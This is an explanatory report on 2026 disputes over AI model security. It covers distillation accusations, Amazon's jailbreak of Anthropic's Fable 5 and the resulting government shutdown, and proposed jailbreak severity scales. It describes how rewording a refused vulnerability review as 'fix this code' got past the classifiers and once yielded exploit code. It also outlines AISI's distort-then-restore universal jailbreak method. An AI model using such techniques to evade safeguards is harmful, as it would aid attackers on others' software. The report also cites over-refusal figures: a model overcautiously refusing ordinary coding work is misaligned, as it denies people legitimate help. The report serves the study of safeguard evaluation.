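In February 2026 American developers also accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI made the accusation against DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on China. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

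Anthropic argued that copying Claude was a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copied model may pick up Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It also said the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls, since large-scale copying needs advanced chips. Amodei was already campaigning for such controls. A month earlier, as the US moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he had compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

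The number of exchanges is plausible because Anthropic can count them in its own records. Outsiders can't inspect those records, so they have to trust Anthropic on the hardest part, linking the accounts to particular companies. DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the charge while its R1 paper was under review. It said that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its training data included web pages containing AI-written text.

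People also disagree about how much of this conduct is wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long argument over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Using false accounts to get around a ban is hard to defend. Training on a competitor's answers is closer to OpenAI's use of Claude Code while working on GPT-5. Both broke Anthropic's terms, and neither necessarily made anyone less safe.

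The safety argument depends on copying making models more dangerous, but tests of Chinese models offer little evidence that it does. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has the best-documented safety problem of the three but accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, so copying Claude is unlikely to be the main cause of that problem.

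Copied models may even lack some of the original's dangerous abilities. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking because Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This is a guess, and it assumes that Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is true. If it is right, Anthropic's safeguards also gave some protection against misuse of the copies.

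## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the government's shutdown order

Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 led to the model being taken off the market about a day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials, whereas American developers' warnings about Chinese models led mainly to more testing.

Fable 5 was the public version of a type of model that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. Anthropic released the first of these models, Claude Mythos, in April 2026, but only to members of its cyber-defence programme, Project Glasswing. Members use Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers discover them. The model could find flaws that human experts had missed for decades and combine several into a complete attack without help. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon was one of the programme's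 first members.

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests.

### From release to restoration

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and that the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, reported that Commerce Department agencies had tested the model and approved it for launch only days earlier.

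Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a jailbreak. Amazon told Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the problem with US officials. The main press accounts differ on what happened next:

| | Herrera and Nolan, for Fortune | Axios | Financial Times, in The Irish Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Amazon spoke to officials | Thursday, June 11 | Thursday night | Friday, June 12 |
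| What it raised | The jailbreak, and the hacking abilities of all frontier models | A jailbreak that gave access to parts of Mythos | The jailbreak, and broader concerns about frontier models |
| What happened before the 90-minute deadline | No warning, according to a source familiar with Anthropic | Hours of talks, according to an official | No detailed explanation, according to a person close to Anthropic |

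The accounts of Amazon's calls may all be right, since Jassy could have spoken to officials on both days. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them.

The accounts of Friday are harder to reconcile. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both Sacks's version and the claim from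 Anthropic's side that it had no earlier warning. The two sides may have argued for hours without officials giving Anthropic the technical details. Either way, Anthropic had less than a day to respond, while security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

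Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the evening of June 30, 18 days after the shutdown. Customers regained access the next day.

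### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of the public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read it. Moussouris runs Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

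In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote some new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and another Anthropic model, Opus, to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

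A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Security teams often use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand a problem. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on Fable 5's ability to write such code. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its statement on the night of the shutdown, which described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

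Ma (2026), in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, reports that Moussouris insisted the technique was not a jailbreak. The technique does meet the usual definition, though only as a narrow jailbreak. Her more important point was that people who defend software need to make this request every day. A model that refused to find, fix and test vulnerabilities would be much less useful to them.

Some descriptions of the report overstated its findings. The law firm Mayer Brown, summarising press coverage in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), wrote that the technique gave access to capabilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. But Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that the researchers had found no such vulnerabilities in real software.

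### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic tried to measure how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. It found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model.

Anthropic stood to gain a lot from this result. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that Amazon's findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the controls. Moussouris said the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what specialists think about AI and software security in general than of what Amazon found.

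The comparison with other models also has a weakness. Amazon used known and planted vulnerabilities, which weaker models may have found only because they were easy to find. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which can find vulnerabilities that other models miss. The greater worry was that "fix this code" would also work on difficult software and give an attacker that ability. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the public evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Amazon did not demonstrate one.

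Administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had started on a fix or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

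Anthropic had given officials some reason to worry by warning publicly that models like Mythos were exceptionally dangerous. Those warnings made it awkward for its defenders to argue that Fable 5 was "not uniquely good" at hacking. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* suggests that making this argument risked giving up the moral high ground.

There was also a report that attackers were already using the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor's sources said the government suspected a group linked to China, but the government's evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Evidence of an attack in progress would have been a good reason to act within hours. But the government had given no official explanation of the controls by June 18, when a bipartisan group of House members demanded one (Duncan,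 2026).

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

### The legal basis for the shutdown

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

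The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, which is why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

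The government used these powers in two new ways, treating an AI model as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

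Export controls were a strange response to a jailbreak, since American and foreign criminals could use the same three words. But the government had few other ways to act quickly. An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary cooperation with AI developers but gave the government no power to stop a release. The order also called for a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, but officials were still setting it up.

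### The repaired safeguards

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so an attacker could get much the same help from it unless its own safeguards block the request. The classifier may still be useful if it stops people from using the same wording to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

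The new classifier's main drawback is that Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* includes some outside figures. In one test, Fable 5 refused about 35% of long tasks, sometimes because it mistook science questions for cybersecurity or biology. The safeguards Fable 5 had at launch were already strict enough that security experts joked about them, and these figures do not separate their effect from the new classifier's.

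Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the burden falls mostly on organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos. She also thinks other American developers will make their filters too sensitive in order to avoid similar treatment.

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that had restricted the model, so it had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But this is Anthropic's summary, and it gave no figures from the tests. If the original safeguards were also that strong, it is harder to justify taking the model away from everyone.

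An outside test also suggests that Fable 5 was better protected than Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the shutdown. Nicola Franco, a researcher at AI4I, used automated attacks to try to make Anthropic's models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. The best attack succeeded on 6.1% of the requests with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

### Amazon's conflicting roles

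Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. It had put in at least $13 billion by June, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that its latest quarterly filing listed $18 billion. Amazon's shares give it little control because they are non-voting, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and rents computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036. A company that sells Fable 5 to its own customers has good reason to test the model, whatever it thinks of Anthropic.

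Amazon also develops competing models. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Nova models as offering "frontier intelligence". Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that the big cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

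As a Glasswing partner, Amazon had also used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in its own software, so its security staff knew better than most outsiders what an attacker might do with an unprotected version. This makes their concern more credible, but officials were still relying on a company that was Anthropic's investor, supplier, customer and competitor.

### The case for a good-faith warning

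The best evidence for Amazon's good faith is that it told Anthropic first. According to two sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy then raised the jailbreak during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for another reason. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models, which he would have had little reason to add if Amazon were trying to damage Anthropic.

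Nolan cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said government officials had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon told them about the flaw in response to that request. That seems at odds with the account that Jassy raised it on a call about something else, although both could be true. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

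Most of this evidence comes from people close to Amazon, who have an interest in making the company look good. Amazon also seems to have given Anthropic too little time to respond. Fable 5 was released on a Tuesday, so if Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday, Anthropic had at most two days before the government knew. Google's Project Zero gives companies seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw. Telling Anthropic first was therefore much less of a concession than a normal embargo would have been.

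Amazon also seems to have tested only Anthropic's models. Moussouris mentions no others in describing the report. Resilient Cyber wrote that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, including its own, but this appears to be a mistake. Anthropic ran those comparisons, and none of the models it named were Amazon's. Jassy's general remark about frontier models was no substitute for test results. If Amazon had shown officials that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the officials would have found it harder to explain why they acted only against Anthropic.

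Jassy may not have expected an export control, which the government had never used this way before. But Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the hostility between Anthropic and the administration. A more cautious executive might have given Anthropic time to respond, or at least sent officials a comparison with other models.

### The case for commercial leverage

The commercial explanation depends mostly on Amazon's rivalry with Google. In April, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion more. Less than a month later, Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and to rent a data centre from SpaceX. Amazon and Google also make competing AI chips, and Amazon sells AI agents that find and fix software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's models do. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests that Amazon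 might have been warning its partner, but expresses doubt that Amazon would try to damage Anthropic for competitive reasons.

Amazon had a lot to lose from such a plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic holding by about $50.5 billion in the quarter that included the shutdown, according to a filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the shutdown had wiped out a tenth of that increase, Amazon would have lost about $5 billion on paper. Amazon also lost a product it could sell, and a spokesperson confirmed that the shutdown affected AWS.

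The deal with Google may also have been less of a threat than it seemed. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's draft prospectus showed that it had committed $111 billion to Google's cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's. Anthropic has to pay these amounts even if it doesn't use the computing power. Amazon therefore had a secure contract almost as large as Google's, and attacking Anthropic would have put the finances of one of Amazon's own customers at risk.

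None of this rules out a commercial motive. Limits on all the most capable models could help a company whose own models are less capable, so even Jassy's broader concern could have served Amazon's interests. But using the report to pressure a partner would have been reckless, since Amazon could not control how far the government would go. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Amazon intended to do this.

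### Who gained while the models were offline

Chinese developers benefited most clearly. Within a day of the shutdown, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no government could withdraw in the same way. The company presented the controls as proof that foreign customers can't rely on American models. aicentral reported in *Investor and Informant* that Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. Moonshot released a new coding model at about the same time. Both companies had presumably been preparing these releases for weeks.

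It is less clear how many customers switched. Resilient Cyber reported that businesses were moving to cheaper open-weight models, and that Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many developers. That figure was for May, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, but any advantage was brief. On June 26 it began releasing GPT-5.6 to only about 20 trusted organisations, at the government's request. Amazon's own models also stayed on sale, though there is no evidence that many customers moved to them. The companies that most obviously gained had no known part in the warning, which is another reason not to infer a motive from who benefited.

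### A government already looking for grounds

The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to ban the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after the two sides failed to agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court.

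Security officials were separately worried about foreign access to Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive the model, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

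The same report said the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests the order may already have been prepared.

The order fits this earlier worry better than Amazon's report. It restricted foreign nationals, who were no more able than Americans to use the jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, which was not available to the public and had fewer safeguards to get past. If officials had been concerned only about the jailbreak, they could have limited the order to Fable 5.

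Political hostility may also have played a part. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the shutdown by writing that every day proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department. Moussouris's politics had no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous, but an unnamed source told Axios that consulting her had not helped Anthropic, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

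But hostility alone doesn't explain the government's behaviour. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told the Financial Times that a fix could end the standoff, and one did. Agencies in the Commerce Department had approved Fable 5 only days before the shutdown order, and other parts of the government were still using Anthropic's best models. The later limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that officials were worried about more than one company.

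The most likely explanation is that Amazon gave a mostly sincere warning to officials who already wanted to restrict Mythos. The report gave them a reason to act at once, but they might have imposed controls eventually without it. Amazon still deserves some criticism for going to the government so soon and without a comparison to other developers' models. The government's failure was larger, because it acted before anyone independent had established how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

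The shutdown could also make developers less willing to tell officials about dangers in their own models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in Ma's article that Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Anthropic still promised to give the government earlier access to its models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously harm the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

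## The scale proposed for rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Amazon's jailbreak partly because they judged it in different terms. Anthropic focused on how much it unlocked, calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration, as CNAS notes, stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Soon after the launch, Anthropic also rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may have been right, but it was applying its own definition to a complaint about its own product.

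A shared way to rate jailbreaks matters more when a competitor finds the flaw. The competitor can count the forbidden requests that its jailbreak unlocks, the model's developer can point to weaker models that do the same things, and a government can judge by how dangerous the model would be with no safeguards. All three could be telling the truth and still want opposite decisions. Security specialists share a system for rating software vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), so two companies that disagree about a flaw can at least identify which input to the score they dispute. AI developers had nothing similar for jailbreaks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, they usually described a model's safeguards by comparing it with its predecessor, which doesn't show customers how those safeguards compare with a competitor's.

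### How the scale works

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
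| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets and types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

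Capability gain, which is about hacking expertise, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponization, which is about skill in using language models. If someone has to coax a model for days before it produces an expert-level attack, the jailbreak scores high for gain and low for ease. If the model produces many useless attacks along with the good ones and only an expert can tell them apart, the gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

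The scoring goes like this:

1. The reviewer scores capability gain. If it is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Otherwise, the reviewer scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores.
3. The total gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (None), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical).
4. The reviewer can raise this level but can't lower it.

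Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already include such examples.

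Because the scores are added up, a jailbreak can get a modest total even if one of its results is extremely dangerous. The power to raise the level is meant to deal with this. Anthropic suggests raising the level if a jailbreak reveals a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if developers can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

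The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, but not from entering low scores in the first place. A capability gain of 0 ends the process before anyone looks at the other axes. Anthropic's draft allows a higher level "where it is judged" that the calculation understates the risk, but doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

### One vulnerability at two dates

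Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in logging software used by a huge number of other programs. In two versions, the model finds it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, and the jailbreak is rated more severe than in the third, where a present-day model finds it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so in the third version the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model finds the same vulnerability.

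The case also shows why a reviewer might need to raise a jailbreak's level. If the technique found Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total. In 2021, that total would have understated the seriousness of a prompt that revealed one of the worst vulnerabilities in years.

A score is hard to interpret without a date because the comparison changes over time. If a competitor reports a jailbreak in March and the developer scores it in June, after other companies have released stronger models, the score could be lower just because the developer waited. If hacking ability reaches Chinese open-weight models after six to eight months, as CAISI's evaluations suggest, a jailbreak that gives a large capability gain today could give none within a year. Competitors in a dispute should therefore compare the jailbreak with the tools that were available when it was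 reported.

### Scoring Amazon's report

The CJS draft appeared after the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5, so officials couldn't have used it during the dispute. Applying it afterwards gives very different results depending on whose account of the facts the reviewer accepts:

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit | High, because the jailbreak gave access to some of Mythos's abilities |
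| Breadth | No score needed | High, if "fix this code" works on most software |
| Ease of weaponization | No score needed | Fairly high, since the prompt is simple, though Amazon's researchers did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | No score needed | Low if only Amazon had the technique, high if attackers were already using it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Nearly all of the disagreement is about capability gain, which an independent tester could investigate by giving the same prompt and some difficult, unfamiliar software to Fable 5 and several other models. If only Fable 5 found serious vulnerabilities, the government's fear was justified. Amazon's test on known and planted vulnerabilities can't settle the question. A reviewer who scores only what Amazon demonstrated should choose a score at or near 0, but scoring what the technique might do requires guessing.

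Scoring capability gain as 0 rather than "close to 0" makes an awkwardly large difference to the rating. If a reviewer gave Amazon's jailbreak 2 on each of the other three axes, a gain of 1 would bring the total to 7, but a gain of 0 would make it CJS-0 because the other scores wouldn't count. Anthropic's first outline of the scale, published on June 30, did not include this sharp drop. It said only that a jailbreak would score low for gain if existing tools could do the same.

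Amazon's report also shows a problem with how the draft scores discoverability. The draft gives 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the full score to one so easy to find that it is effectively public. "Fix this code" arguably fits both descriptions, because Amazon reported it privately but programmers type that sort of request every day.

A jailbreak could be rated CJS-0 even if the safeguards had not worked as Anthropic intended. Alongside the scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list includes writing exploits, and in one case Fable 5 wrote an exploit for Amazon's researchers. A developer can therefore admit that a model broke its rules and still use this scale to rate the breach as not severe.

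### What a competitor could do with the formula

Whoever finds a jailbreak can raise its score by publishing it. If Amazon's researchers had posted their method online, its discoverability score would have risen to the maximum, which would have raised the total score unless the capability gain was 0. The increase is justified because publication helps attackers, but it also lets a competitor publish a jailbreak and then cite the higher rating as evidence that the flaw was already serious before publication. Reviewers could prevent this by recording one score at the time of the private report and another after publication.

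If a developer persuades finders to sign confidentiality agreements, its jailbreaks will score lower for discoverability, even if attackers are close to finding them independently. This incentive for secrecy is good if it leads the developer to treat finders well and quickly fix the flaws they report, but bad if the agreements mainly keep embarrassing findings quiet.

Under the rules for capability gain, a developer that wants a low score has to show that other tools can do what its jailbroken model can, and the most convincing examples are often competitors' models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by announcing what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do. The scale is meant to calm disputes between developers, but it could lead each accused company to publish tests of several competitors' models.

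One company's weak safeguards can also make other companies' jailbreaks seem less serious. If a developer releases a poorly safeguarded model that is as good at hacking as Fable 5, attackers can use that model instead, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little danger. This reasoning is sound but limited. In July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) also noted that attackers can move to another model when one refuses. But if every developer compares its failures with everyone else's, each new jailbreak can score low while the total danger increases.

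The developer with the most capable model has the opposite problem, because it has nobody to compare itself with. A company a year behind could report a jailbreak in the leading model and see it rated severe, even though the same technique would score 0 in its own model. The gap in ratings reflects a real difference in risk, but it also gives weaker developers more to gain from testing the leader's model than the leader has from testing theirs.

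0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, describes its scale in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and companies they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every company's model therefore scores higher with 0DIN, whereas the CJS scale tends to give a jailbreak a lower score when other models will do the same work.

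Each approach suits a different decision. A government considering taking one model off the market needs to know what attackers would lose, which may be nothing if other models will help them. Companies deciding how urgently to fix a shared weakness should care about the total harm, so 0DIN's measure is more useful to them. It also gives a finder less reason to single out one competitor, since a jailbreak scores higher if the finder shows that other companies' models share the weakness.

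### The axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, four days before Anthropic's first outline. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's. "Universality" corresponds to breadth, but also covers subjects beyond hacking, such as chemical and biological weapons. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the results are and whether people could get them elsewhere, much like capability gain. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, so it combines discoverability with part of Anthropic's ease-of-weaponization axis.

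The remaining axis, "depth", has no direct counterpart on the CJS scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question, one that lasts through a conversation and one that keeps working while a model carries out a long task alone. This is a valuable addition because someone who gets a single forbidden answer still has to do the rest of the work, while a jailbroken agent might do most of it. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by giving a higher score for ease of weaponization when the model does more of the work.

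CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a single score, and it has no rule that ends the assessment if attackers can already get the same results elsewhere. This would give reviewers more freedom, making the outcome harder to predict but also harder to manipulate by targeting one number. The reviewers would come from CAISI and the National Security Agency rather than from the company whose model failed.

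CNAS also wants the government to match its response to the risk. The options, from mildest to most severe, are fixing the particular jailbreak, repairing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and banning public access. The order against Fable 5 in theory only limited who could use the model, but in practice it was a ban.

Anthropic's plans concern what developers should do. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. A severity level doesn't provide one, because officials could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still disagree about whether that justifies a shutdown.

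### The different response to OpenAI's jailbreaks

Governments do not seem to have based their responses on severity. AISI's April jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was universal, while Amazon's jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 was narrow, yet OpenAI appears to have had less trouble than Anthropic. There is no sign that the US government asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5.

CNAS connects the GPT-5.5 result with AISI's new attack method. The attacker starts with a large batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and randomly distorts the text until some get through. The proportion that gets through is the score, and the attacker looks for additional wording that raises it. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion, adjusting the wording to keep the score high, until the model answers the prompts in their normal form. The attack doesn't require access to the model's internals.

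A universal jailbreak of this kind would score high for breadth on any of the scales. Its discoverability would be low as long as AISI kept the wording private. But AISI had published the method, which helps other skilled attackers find their own jailbreaks. The capability gain is harder to estimate because it depends on what GPT-5.5 could do in April that other public tools couldn't.

US officials could argue that Mythos's greater abilities justify treating the two models differently, because a small hole in the safeguards around a very dangerous model can matter more than a large hole around a less dangerous one. This argument is reasonable and compatible with Anthropic's own emphasis on capability gain, but it requires the small hole to give access to the dangerous abilities, which Amazon hadn't shown.

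Amazon's jailbreak led to the shutdown, although AISI, a specialist government tester, had also jailbroken Fable 5 and found what looks like a deeper weakness. This makes the government's reaction harder to explain. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed AISI's jailbreak in the document describing Fable 5's tests. AISI took hours to get a jailbreak that worked for single exchanges and days to extend it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, which is the most serious kind on CNAS's depth axis. Anthropic may have repaired the weakness before launch, and it maintained on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

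Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Again, no government seems to have taken public action in response. Officials had asked OpenAI to limit the model's early release, but as a precaution rather than in response to a jailbreak.

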